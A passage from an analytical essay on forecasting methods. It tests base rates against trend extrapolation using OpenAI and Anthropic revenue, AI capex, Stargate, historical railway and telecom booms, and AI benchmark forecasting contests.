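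Growing tenfold in seven years requires growth of 39 percent a year, and doing so in three years requires 115 percent, so the forecast requires growth much faster than the record. The comparison shows the fastest growth so far, but it includes only seven companies, all of them successes. It doesn't measure what share of the companies that reached $10 billion and tried to go further succeeded. Moderna and Cheniere Energy also grew quickly to $10 billion, but neither has passed $40 billion.

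FutureSearch used a similar list in the opposite way. Microsoft took 28 years to go from $1 billion to $100 billion, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance 6. FutureSearch calculated that the time had been falling by about 40 percent a decade, which would put OpenAI at $100 billion in 2027. Treating the base rate as a trend is reasonable if companies now spread new products faster, but five hand-picked winners are weak evidence of one. A list of the fastest companies of each period also can't show whether the typical company is growing faster than before.

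### Choosing the class by its results

Size is only one way to pick similar companies. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, tested the alternatives on 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. Their method works in three steps:

1. Choose one characteristic, such as operating margin (profit from operations as a share of sales).
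2. For each company, find the past cases closest to it on that characteristic. The class is the nearest 1, 2.5 or 5 percent of cases.
3. Use the sales growth that followed in those cases as the forecast distribution.

Theising and colleagues then looked at where each company's actual growth fell within its class. If the classes are well chosen, a tenth of companies should land in the bottom tenth of their class, half in the bottom half, and so on. They measured the gap between the expected and actual shares at nine percentiles between the 1st and 99th. Theising (2024) extended the test to classes built from several characteristics at once in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*.

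| How the test chose the class | Average gap, one-year growth | Average gap, three-year growth |
|---|---|---|
| Several characteristics together | 0.05 points | 0.16 points |
| Change in operating margin over six or seven years | 0.17 points | 0.32 points |
| All firms, with no selection | 0.50 points | 1.03 points |
| Size, by Mauboussin and Callahan's method | 0.57 points | 1.14 points |
| Industry | 0.73 points | 1.58 points |

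Selecting companies of similar size did slightly worse than not selecting any subset, and comparing companies within an industry, a common practice, did worse still. Past sales growth was among the most useful characteristics for choosing comparisons. That supports counting OpenAI's recent growth in its favour, although 250 percent growth is far outside the usual range for a company of its size.

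Still, dropping size from the OpenAI test would be a mistake. The gaps measure calibration, and a class can be well calibrated without being informative about an individual company, like a forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half of days. The measurements also stop at the 99th percentile, well short of the outcomes that matter here. Most firms in the data are small, with median sales of $68 million in early-1980s dollars. Among all firms, 2.5 percent of five-year periods had growth above 63 percent a year after inflation. Pooling small firms with giants would therefore give OpenAI's 72.7 percent forecast a chance of perhaps 1 in 50, even though none of the 16,400 periods for large companies matched it.

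The best methods also need data that OpenAI can't provide, namely several years of a company's own margins and up to 30 years of past cases. The five-year results have another weakness, because only 76 percent of firms were still in the data five years later. Firms drop out if they go bankrupt, but also if they are acquired while growing quickly.

Theising and colleagues also compared their classes with stock analysts' one-year forecasts for two companies, starting from 2018. For the manufacturer 3M, 15 analysts expected growth between −2.4 and 3.3 percent. This range was slightly below the middle of the class, so it showed no sign of optimism. But it was very narrow compared with the spread of growth in the class, which had a standard deviation of about 13 points, and readers could easily have mistaken the analysts' agreement for certainty.

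For Amazon, 43 analysts expected sales growth of between 13.9 and 22.8 percent. Only about 12 percent of the companies in the reference class had grown faster than the highest forecast, and about 23 percent had grown faster than the lowest. Theising and colleagues thought this should make analysts re-examine their reasons. Amazon's sales then rose by about 20 percent in 2019, within the analysts' range. A forecast cut to the class median of 3.7 percent would have been far too low. The analysts had good reasons for their forecasts in this case, but it is still right to ask for such reasons, and one company can't discredit the method.

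### What happened to revenue

If OpenAI's revenue had grown at a constant 108 percent a year, it would have been $7.7 billion in 2025 and $16 billion in 2026. Actual revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $10 billion, and a run rate of about $50 billion implies another $12.5 billion in the fourth. Those two quarters together would exceed the $16 billion that constant growth gives for all of 2026.

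After two flat months, OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to the Wall Street Journal report relayed by The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) adds that growth had sped up in the third quarter, but that individuals and businesses then increased their spending less than OpenAI expected. The report's sources blamed the weak reception of the GPT-6.2 model.

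A shortfall of nearly 20 percent implies that OpenAI's internal outlook was roughly $62 billion, which was an ambitious target. Epoch AI cites investor reporting that the company had earlier budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026. From a run rate of about $21 billion at the start of the year, that growth would bring it to $46 billion, a level OpenAI has already passed despite falling short of its more recent outlook.

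The pause matters less for 2029. To go from a run rate of $50 billion to revenue of $145 billion in 2029, OpenAI has to grow about 50 percent a year, or 3.5 percent a month. Two flat months put it about 7 percent behind that path, which is hardly more than the error in reported run rates, but a flat year would be much more serious.

Growth of 50 percent a year from here would still be exceptional. In Theising and colleagues' data, companies in 3M's size class grew more than 45 percent a year after inflation in about 0.5 percent of three-year periods. The very largest companies never did, though that class contains fewer cases. OpenAI's early success therefore means that its projection now requires growth a few large companies may have achieved, whereas before it required growth that no company in the class had achieved.

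Anthropic grew much faster. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of November 2. If it had promised growth of 108 percent a year for five years from that $1.4 billion quarter, it would have needed only 34 percent a year for the last four years to keep the promise. Mauboussin and Callahan did not test Anthropic, but a check based on the same records would have raised a false alarm by rejecting an accurate forecast of its growth that year.

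The companies also underestimated their own growth. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier projected a combined $85 billion in revenue for 2027, figures that The Information called optimistic. In the third quarter of 2026 they took in $27 billion, an annual rate of $108 billion.

Combined revenue grew faster as it got larger, the reverse of the usual pattern. You and Bye put the growth at 3.1 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and an annual rate of 7.5 times in the first part of 2026. They suggest that AI coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025 to cause a temporary surge, much as ChatGPT had earlier. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and about threefold in 2024. Anthropic's growth has already slowed, from about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third.

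The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic books its sales through cloud platforms gross and OpenAI books them net. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $40, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and OpenAI would record $60. This difference inflates Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but it can't explain Anthropic's growth. Even if OpenAI's method removed half of the $17 billion and none of the earlier $1.4 billion, Anthropic's revenue would still have risen sixfold in a year.

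### Base rate, trend and judgment compared

In May 2025, FutureSearch published a forecast of OpenAI's revenue that can be used to compare three methods from the same starting point. It estimated that OpenAI's revenue run rate was $8 billion in March 2025 and tripling each year. Its median forecast was $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80 percent chance of between $11 billion and $70 billion.

FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, explains the forecasting method in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*. The forecasters extrapolated OpenAI's early revenue, then adjusted for competition, lawsuits and the loss of researchers. They expected growth to slow, and their median forecast included very little revenue from agents that replace workers.

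The table shows what each method implied for the end of November 2026, when the reported run rate was about $50 billion. The FutureSearch figure assumes steady growth from $8 billion to the median of $39 billion.

| Method | Implied run rate, end of November 2026 | Reported figure as a multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in the reference class, 7% a year | $9 billion | 5.6 |
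| FutureSearch's median | $26 billion | 1.9 |
| Trend extrapolation, tripling each year | $50 billion | 1.0 |

Trend extrapolation was by far the most accurate. The first row is a harsh version of the base rate because it uses the class average unadjusted, which Mauboussin and Callahan never recommended. FutureSearch's median was about half the actual figure, although its range was wide enough to include it. OpenAI's run rate passed $40 billion by August 2026, nearly a year before the date for which the median forecast was $39 billion.

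The near-perfect match in the last row is partly luck. In 2025, Epoch AI fitted its own trend to OpenAI's revenue and found that it had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year since the end of 2023, with a run rate of $13 billion in August 2025. Epoch AI predicted more than $20 billion by the end of that year. Continuing the same trend gives the following comparison.

| Date | Run rate on Epoch AI's trend | Reported run rate |
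|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21 billion | About $21 billion |
| June 2026 | $35 billion | Roughly $25 billion |
| Late August 2026 | $45 billion | Over $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | About $50 billion |
| End of November 2026 | $61 billion | About $50 billion |

The trend was right at the end of 2025 and in September 2026, but too high in between and afterwards. Some of the gap in June may come from slow reporting. An analyst who checked the trend only in September would have thought it much more reliable than one who checked it in June or November.

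The same method did poorly for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year, with weak evidence that growth had slowed to sevenfold since July 2025. The run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, so tenfold growth would have raised it to about $34 billion by the end of July 2026, and sevenfold growth to $28 billion. The reported figure was $65 billion. Growth had accelerated, although the statistical test had favoured a slowdown by odds of 7 to 1.

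Epoch AI's trends also implied that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion each. By You and Bye's figures, the two were roughly level around the end of March, at a little under $30 billion. That is within Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of February 2026 to April 2027, but the interval was so wide that the date was likely to fall within it. The companies would have drawn level later if their figures had been calculated on the same accounting basis.

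Detailed reasoning about the business had mixed results too. Schwarz expected Anthropic to be vulnerable to price competition among AI model sellers, because most of its revenue came from companies that used its models in their own software and could easily switch suppliers. But Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold. He was more accurate about what would drive large gains. He named agents as the only plausible source, and You and Bye credit coding agents with much of the 2026 surge.

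These results don't show that trend extrapolation is the best method for companies in general. OpenAI and Anthropic became famous because they kept growing, so testing on them favours a method that assumes growth will continue. Anyone who had extrapolated Moderna's rapid rise to $10 billion would have been badly wrong. A fair test would apply all three methods to every company that was growing quickly in 2025, including those that have since stalled.

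### What has to wait until 2029

FutureSearch's forecast can be checked in mid-2027. OpenAI would exceed the forecast's range if its run rate passed $70 billion by then, which would require 40 percent growth in seven months. OpenAI's own projection of $145 billion can be checked only against its 2029 accounts, and Oracle's forecast runs to May 2030. Schwarz called a slightly lower OpenAI projection, $125 billion for 2029, "highly implausible in practice", and that judgment can't be checked until the 2029 accounts are available either.

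If OpenAI falls short of $145 billion in 2029, that would be only weak evidence for the base rate. A shortfall would favour a forecaster who gave OpenAI a 0.13 percent chance of reaching that figure over one who gave it 20 percent by a ratio of only 1.25, because both thought a shortfall more likely. Success would favour the second forecaster by a ratio of about 150.

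## Records of investment booms, large projects and spending forecasts

OpenAI's revenue for 2029 is still unknown, but enough time has passed to check many older claims about new technologies. A few minutes of arithmetic would have shown that some of them were false, but others that looked just as unlikely came true.

### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 a US Commerce Department paper reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It attributed the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest carriers of that traffic. People repeated the claim for years, often saying that traffic doubled every three or four months. In 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that such growth proved US fibre supply could not keep up with demand.

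The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, multiplied it out. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, uses a doubling every three months, which is growth by a factor of 16 a year. The slightly slower 100-day version fails in the same way:

1. At the end of 1994 the US internet backbone, the network's main long-distance links, carried about 15 terabytes a month. This figure is reliable because the government funded the backbone and measured it.
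2. Doubling every 100 days means 3.65 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of 12.6. Over six years, traffic grows by a factor of about 3.9 million.
3. By the end of 2000 the backbone would have carried about 59 exabytes (59 million terabytes) a month.
4. Shared among 500 million people, a generous count of the world's users, that is about 360,000 bits per second each, day and night.

Most users in 2000 had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second. They typically connected for less than an hour a day and averaged about 5,000 bits per second while connected. If 500 million of them had each connected for a full hour a day at that average rate, they would have produced about 34,000 terabytes a month, or 1/1,700 of the traffic the claim implied. Faster business connections could not have made up so large a difference.

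Traffic had grown at roughly the claimed rate in 1995 and 1996, then went back to doubling about once a year. Odlyzko and a colleague, Kerry Coffman, published that finding in 1998, two years before Crowe spoke to the analysts. Checking the claim against an upper bound for a single year would not have exposed the error, because growth by a factor of 12.6 was possible from such a small start. The claim became absurd only when people applied it year after year.

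In *off-topic*, an email to network engineers, Odlyzko suggests that people had confused traffic with capacity. In May 2000 UUNET's Mike O'Dell said that the company's network capacity was doubling every four months. At the end of that year he said that traffic was doubling every year. Capacity can grow faster than traffic for a time, but only by leaving more of the network idle. US companies wasted about $100 billion on long-distance fibre during the boom.

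### Britain's railways in the 1840s

In 1845 British investors, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, were putting money into railways at an extraordinary rate. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, works out how much revenue they needed. Their plans implied a total investment of £200 million to £400 million by about 1850, and they expected dividends of 10 percent. If running costs took a third of revenue, then

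revenue needed = 10% of capital / (1 − 1/3) = 15% of capital,

or £30 million to £60 million a year. Railway revenue in 1845 was £6 million. The upper figure would have been more than a tenth of Britain's GDP and about as much as the country paid in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

At least one person did a similar calculation during the boom. In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner pointed out in the *Edinburgh Review* that existing lines needed £3,000 of revenue per mile to earn about 5 percent. At that rate, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on the 9,000 miles then planned, and passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. Lardner gave this about 200 words in an article of 25,000 and did not say that such growth was impossible. Odlyzko found only one British reviewer or editor who seemed to notice the passage.

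Investors could also have set a bound from road traffic. In the 1830s railway promoters hired "traffic takers", who counted the coaches on existing roads and assumed that a railway would carry twice as many passengers. Tax records imply that coach passengers in England and Wales travelled about 358 million miles in 1834. At a fare of two old pence a mile, with 240 pence to the pound, a national network would earn

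358 million × 2 × 2 / 240 ≈ £6 million.

If freight kept its 1845 proportion, it would add about £3 million, for a total of £9 million. The railways took in £14.4 million in 1851, 60 percent more than this supposed maximum, because the method ignored economic growth and freight grew especially fast. The bound was poor, but it was good enough to rule out figures of £30 million to £60 million. In 1846, Parliament authorized a record 4,538 miles of railway and stopped requiring evidence about traffic.

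Economists still dispute whether the investors were irrational, but the revenue calculation holds either way. It applied only to a particular date, however. A sceptic who concluded that railways could never earn £60 million would have been wrong, because their revenue reached £109 million in 1905. In 1846 the politician James Morrison suggested that railway profits might reach £28 million in 20 or 30 years, and they did so in 29.

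### Half the electric grid

In May 1999 *Forbes* published an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills headlined "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". According to its text, as reproduced in Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used*, creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. RMI, the energy institute that published the exchange, summarizes the underlying claim as 8 percent of US electricity in 1998, rising to 50 percent in 2008. It adds that the paper behind the claim was written for a group funded by the coal industry.

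Mills's 8 percent came to 295 terawatt-hours (TWh). Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) examined each of his assumptions in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, within seven months of the article.

| Equipment | Mills's estimate | Corrected estimate | Main corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes for large websites | 72 TWh | 5.5 TWh | 19 kilowatts each, including cooling, instead of 250 |
| Smaller web servers | 52 TWh | 2.1 TWh | Several websites share a server, and each server uses less power |
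| Telephone exchanges | 43 TWh | 4.8 TWh | Electricity per minute of calls, from a phone company |
| Office computers | 44 TWh | 7.2 TWh | 200 watts each instead of 1,000 |
| Home computers | 31 TWh | 5 TWh | 200 watts each, and fewer hours online |
| Total, with routers and manufacturing | 295 TWh | About 37 TWh | |

The mainframe estimate shows how a comparison with one known machine can expose an error. Mills assumed that each of 33,000 mainframes drew 125 kilowatts, not counting cooling, but the IBM mainframe that Mills cited as typical had a maximum rating of 6.4 kilowatts. Even a new supercomputer at Koomey's laboratory, one of the most powerful in the world, drew only 150 kilowatts.

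Mills's growth rate alone would have raised little suspicion. Going from 8 to 50 percent of US electricity in ten years requires the share to grow about 20 percent a year, much slower than internet traffic was growing. But his starting share was too high. From the corrected level of about 1 percent, the same growth leads to roughly 6 percent. The memo did not address future growth, so it refuted the estimate for 1998 but only weakened the forecast.

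Data centres used about 2 percent of US electricity by 2010, according to figures quoted by NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials. Mills also counted home and office computers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but those computers could not have made up the other 48 percentage points. In *Sorry, Wrong Number*, Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) recommended checking any such statistic in three steps: settling what it includes, comparing the data with independent sources, and then testing whether the conclusion follows. Settling what the statistic included would also have caught the confusion over internet capacity.

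### How large projects turn out

Britain's railway investors misjudged costs as well as revenue. *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) reports that investors in the 1830s planned to spend about 8 percent of a year's GDP and ended up spending twice that. Modern planners make similar errors. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg 2005) compares later outcomes with the forecasts made when governments decided to build.

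| Project type | Average cost overrun | Projects with cost data | Actual traffic against forecast | Projects with traffic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 58 | 51.4% lower | 25 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 33 | No figure | None |
| Roads | 20.4% | 167 | 9.5% higher | 183 |

A railway with the average cost overrun and the average ridership shortfall would cost about three times as much per passenger as planned. Nine out of ten projects went over budget, and cost estimates did not improve in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates, and would shrink with experience. He therefore blames optimism and deliberate misstatement by promoters competing for money. If he is right about deliberate misstatement, promoters can't be trusted to choose their own reference class either.

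His later, much larger database covers more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. In *How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, he reports that only 8.5 percent finished both on budget and on time. This standard is strict, because a project that finishes one month late fails it. Many projects that fail it still get built and prove useful.

The British government began using reference class forecasting for large transport projects in 2004. Officials add a percentage, called an uplift, to the planners' cost estimate. Suppose four out of five past railways overran their estimates by 60 percent or less. A new railway would then have about an 80 percent chance of staying within a budget 60 percent above its planners' estimate, provided that it resembles the past railways and its planners are equally optimistic.

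Flyvbjerg cites psychology experiments to argue that taking an outside view makes forecasts more accurate. In one, new college students expected on average to do better than 84 percent of their peers. Students who first had to state their own and their peers' entrance scores rated themselves 20 percent lower. The experiment shows that a reminder of outside evidence reduces optimism, but rating oneself against classmates is very different from budgeting a railway.

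In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke used records of real projects to compare reference class forecasting with computer simulations of a project's possible course and with earned value management, which updates a forecast from the work completed so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time. This is the most relevant evidence in its favour, although a test on finished projects doesn't show how managers behave once they have a larger budget.

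Tim Neerup Themsen reached the opposite conclusion in 2019 from a close study of a Danish public megaproject, where the method produced an inaccurate cost estimate. A single case can't overturn a comparison across many projects, but the method could plausibly fail in practice. If a government adds 50 percent to every budget, planners may expand their designs to use the money, and past overruns would then no longer predict new ones.

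### Stargate

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced the Stargate data-centre programme in January 2025. They promised to invest $500 billion over four years, starting immediately with $100 billion. In September 2025 the partners said they had plans for nearly 7 GW of an intended 10 GW of capacity, with more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

After a sixth of the time allowed for Stargate, the plans covered about 70 percent of its target, but only the first buildings at one site, in Abilene, Texas, were in use. A data centre takes two or three years to build, so this gap doesn't show that the programme was late. Epoch AI lists a projection of more than 9 GW by 2029, which would leave Stargate close to its target.

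Only 8.5 percent of the projects in Flyvbjerg's database finished on budget and on time. Whether that rate applies to Stargate depends on which kinds of project a data centre resembles. The table shows how much capacity $500 billion would buy if the programme had planned on 10 GW and its costs then overran by the average for transport projects.

| Overrun like | Capacity for $500 billion | Cost of the full 10 GW |
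|---|---|---|
| Roads, 20.4% | 8.3 GW | $602 billion |
| Bridges and tunnels, 33.8% | 7.5 GW | $669 billion |
| Rail, 44.7% | 6.9 GW | $724 billion |

These figures probably overstate cost overruns for data centres. A data centre consists of similar halls that builders can repeat, and Flyvbjerg and Gardner find that projects made of repeated parts, such as solar farms, overrun far less than custom-built ones. Factory-made processors also make up more than half the cost in the Goldman Sachs model. If the buildings and power supply overran by 44.7 percent and nothing else did, the total cost would rise by about 20 percent, similar to the overrun for a road.

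The record of cost overruns on large projects is a reason to expect more spending per gigawatt, which would make the promised 10 GW harder to reach but the promised $500 billion easier to spend. An analyst who has learned that large projects disappoint may overlook this difference and doubt both figures. Delays, however, make both harder to achieve.

### Spending that outran the forecasts

Forecasts of hyperscalers' capex have recently been far too low. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street analysts' average forecast implied growth of about 20 percent, but actual growth exceeded 50 percent both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025).

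The forecast for 2024 was reasonable when analysts made it. Capex had grown by an average of 17 percent a year from 2020 to 2023, despite a slight fall in 2023, according to the annual totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. A forecaster who used those years as a base rate would have come close to the consensus. The table compares Vanguard's totals with the consensus and with a crude extrapolation that repeats the previous year's growth.

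| Year | Capex | Consensus forecast | Forecast from repeating last year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | About $185 billion | $149 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | About $289 billion | $377 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion | $527 billion | $718 billion |

Vanguard labels the 2026 figure as actual, although the year is not over. The first two consensus figures come from applying 20 percent growth to Vanguard's totals, and the third is the consensus in December 2025. Extrapolation did worse than the analysts in 2024, when the boom began, and much better in the next two years. No method based on past capex could have predicted the turn in 2024. But analysts expected growth to slow sharply again, from 75 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 percent by the end of 2026.

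Others made the same mistake. In October 2025, JPMorgan analysts predicted growth of 60 percent for 2025 and 30 percent for 2026, according to Fortune's *AI bubble will unlock an 8 trillion opportunity* (2025). Their forecast for 2025 was nearly right, but the year was almost over when they made it.

Goldman Sachs warned at the time that the consensus forecast had been too low for two years running. It calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of the late-1990s telecom boom as a share of GDP. The bank meant this as a historical comparison, not a prediction, but took it as a sign that spending could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion.

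| Figure for 2026 | When | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | December 2025 | $527 billion | All capex of the large public hyperscalers |
| Level matching the telecom peak | December 2025 | $700 billion | The same companies |
| Epoch AI's trend | After 2025 ended | $770 billion | Cash capex and new finance leases of five companies |
| Latest consensus | Late 2026 | $794 billion | All capex of US hyperscalers |

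The third figure comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, which found that spending had grown about 70 percent a year since March 2023 and extrapolated that rate. Analysts and the companies then expected slower growth. In June, Bogaart and colleagues reported that spending was on track with the projection.

The $770 billion and $794 billion figures are close partly because of how capex is defined. Companies differ in whether their announced capex includes finance leases, so Epoch AI built its own measure from their filings. By that measure, the five companies spent about $450 billion in 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives $416 billion for four companies, excluding Oracle and including finance leases for three of the four. Differences of this size are large enough to change which of two good forecasts looks better, but too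 small to explain why the December consensus was about a third below the latest total.

Three low forecasts in a row are weak grounds for adding 40 or 50 percent to the next one. For 2027, that would raise the consensus in Vanguard's chart from about $1.1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion. All three errors come from one boom, and the slowdown that analysts keep predicting will eventually come. Capex has also overtaken operating cash flow since analysts made those three forecasts.

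### Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars

Some people did forecast spending on this scale. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated AI investment at about $150 billion for 2024 and expected roughly $500 billion in 2026, more than $1 trillion a year by 2027, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

Goldman Sachs estimates worldwide AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion, which is twice Aschenbrenner's forecast for that year and a level he expected in 2027. The two measures may not cover exactly the same things, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of two. His forecast would have looked wild next to the consensus in 2024, yet it turned out too low. He combined an inside view of AI progress with a trend of roughly doubling every year, so his success doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

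His later figures can't be checked yet. Goldman Sachs' forecasts imply an average of about $1.6 trillion a year for 2027 and 2028, close to his projected path. The $8 trillion he projects for 2030 would be about 7 percent of today's world GDP. Britain invested a similar share of its GDP in railways at the peak of the 1840s boom.

Some forecasts for new technology have been far too low. In the early 1980s, the consultancy McKinsey predicted for AT&T that the United States would have 800,000 mobile-phone subscribers by 2000. Odlyzko notes that it had more than 100 million, which is more than 125 times the forecast. That error was far larger than the error of the railway investors who hoped for four times the revenue they got.

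### Growth, share of GDP and return

People who compare AI with past booms often reach opposite conclusions from the same history, because they compare different quantities.

| Boom | Spending in the peak year, share of GDP | Growth | What investors got |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | About 2% | Revenue rose about tenfold in six years | Dividends of 4.3% in early 1843, rising to 7.3% in 1847 |
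| British railways, 1840s | About 7% | Revenue had to rise tenfold, and rose 2.5-fold by 1852 | Heavy losses by 1849 |
| US telecoms, late 1990s | About 2% | Investors expected traffic to double every few months, and it doubled yearly | About $100 billion wasted on long-distance fibre |
| US AI investment, 2026 | 1.8% so far | Hyperscaler capex up 87% in a year | Not yet known |

Growth is the weakest of these tests for the railways of the 1840s. A check on growth rates would have passed the claim of a tenfold rise in revenue, because the same industry in the same country had recently grown that much. But the earlier growth started from a tiny base and brought railways to about 1 percent of GDP, while another tenfold rise would have taken them above 10 percent. For AI capex, however, recent growth has predicted the next year's spending better than anything else.

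Measuring past investment booms as a share of GDP shows how much a country has managed to invest before, which helps in judging whether spending can continue. But it can't distinguish the booms that paid off from those that didn't. Railway investment in the 1830s and telecom investment in the 1990s both peaked at around 2 percent of GDP. In December 2025, when the consensus estimate for AI capex was $527 billion, comparison with the telecom peak suggested that AI spending had room to grow. Capex has since passed $700 billion, and the same comparison now seems to be a reason for caution.

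The percentages also depend on what the analyst counts. Goldman Sachs put recent AI capex at 0.8 percent of GDP, compared with peaks of 1.5 percent or more in other technology booms of the past 150 years. But its $700 billion figure would be about 2.2 percent of US GDP. These figures are probably consistent only if the lower percentages leave out some of the companies' ordinary capex.

The ratio to GDP also doesn't show who is paying. S&P Global (2026) reports that large US companies held cash equal to 3.3 times their yearly capex in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. That cash made heavy spending easier to sustain this time, though companies have since used up part of it. The spending is also increasingly concentrated in five companies, which accounted for 13 percent of S&P 500 capex in 2020 and 30 percent in 2025, and analysts expect 52 percent in 2028. If two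 or three of them changed their plans, it would therefore matter more than in a boom with many investors.

Shareholders care most about eventual return, and this is the least encouraging comparison for AI so far. Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs calculated in January 2026 that average capex of $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027 would require yearly profits of more than $1 trillion to maintain the returns investors were used to, according to Fortune (2026). Analysts expected profits of $450 billion in 2026. Using Vanguard's newer totals, average capex for those three years is about $760 billion, which would require yearly profits of more than $1.5 trillion at the same ratio. The companies could earn much less than that and still avoid a loss.

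Returns also take years to appear, and early results can mislead. In January 1840 most of the British railways begun in the 1830s looked like a mistake. Shareholders in a large group of them, excluding three lines that already served the best routes, had paid in £18.0 million for shares then worth £14.9 million. Odlyzko describes sceptics whose objections were often reasonable, since promoters had extrapolated from a couple of successful lines. By the mid-1840s the railways were paying well above the 3 percent available on government bonds. That success encouraged the much larger investments of 1845, which ruined many investors.

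## Records of forecasts about AI capability

Company accounts eventually show whether a forecast of spending or revenue was right. Forecasting contests since 2021 have mostly tested predictions of AI capability against benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Many of the entrants were experienced forecasters who work from base rates and past trends, so their results show how well those methods work for a fast-changing technology. The entrants underestimated progress on most of the benchmarks, sometimes badly, but overestimated some other things.

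### Four benchmarks and a one-day difference

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results.

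| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9 percent when the forecasting contest opened. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points in a year, and it rose by 43.

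That comparison depends heavily on the deadline. Google published its 50.3 percent result on June 30, the day the forecasts came due, and the previous record was about 7 percent. With a deadline of June 29, the same forecast would have been several points too high. The choice of deadline doesn't explain the error in the longer-range forecasts. The median forecast for 2025 was 52 percent, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly optimistic, and AI nearly reached it three years early. By 2025, models were solving about 97 percent of a 500-problem subset.

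Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the failure. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Its members did not have that limit, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

A commenter suggested using the speed at which scores rise on other newly published benchmarks as a reference class, which might have helped. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. This suggests that base rates could have justified a much wider range, even for someone who didn't know how Google would do it, although one example picked after the event can't show that the method would have worked.

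Steinhardt entered his own forecast for 2023. He looked at trends, but also listed ways scores might improve and estimated the gain from each. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well.

Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU badly. Their median forecast was 72.5 percent, but by Steinhardt's estimate, combining two methods that already existed would have scored 74.2 percent. Two questions are too few to show which way of forecasting is better, but someone who followed the research could have avoided this error.

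### Superforecasters and AI experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 participants and 172 questions. Some participants were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters with strong records on mostly political questions. By the time of the institute's accuracy review, the answers to 38 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

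| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

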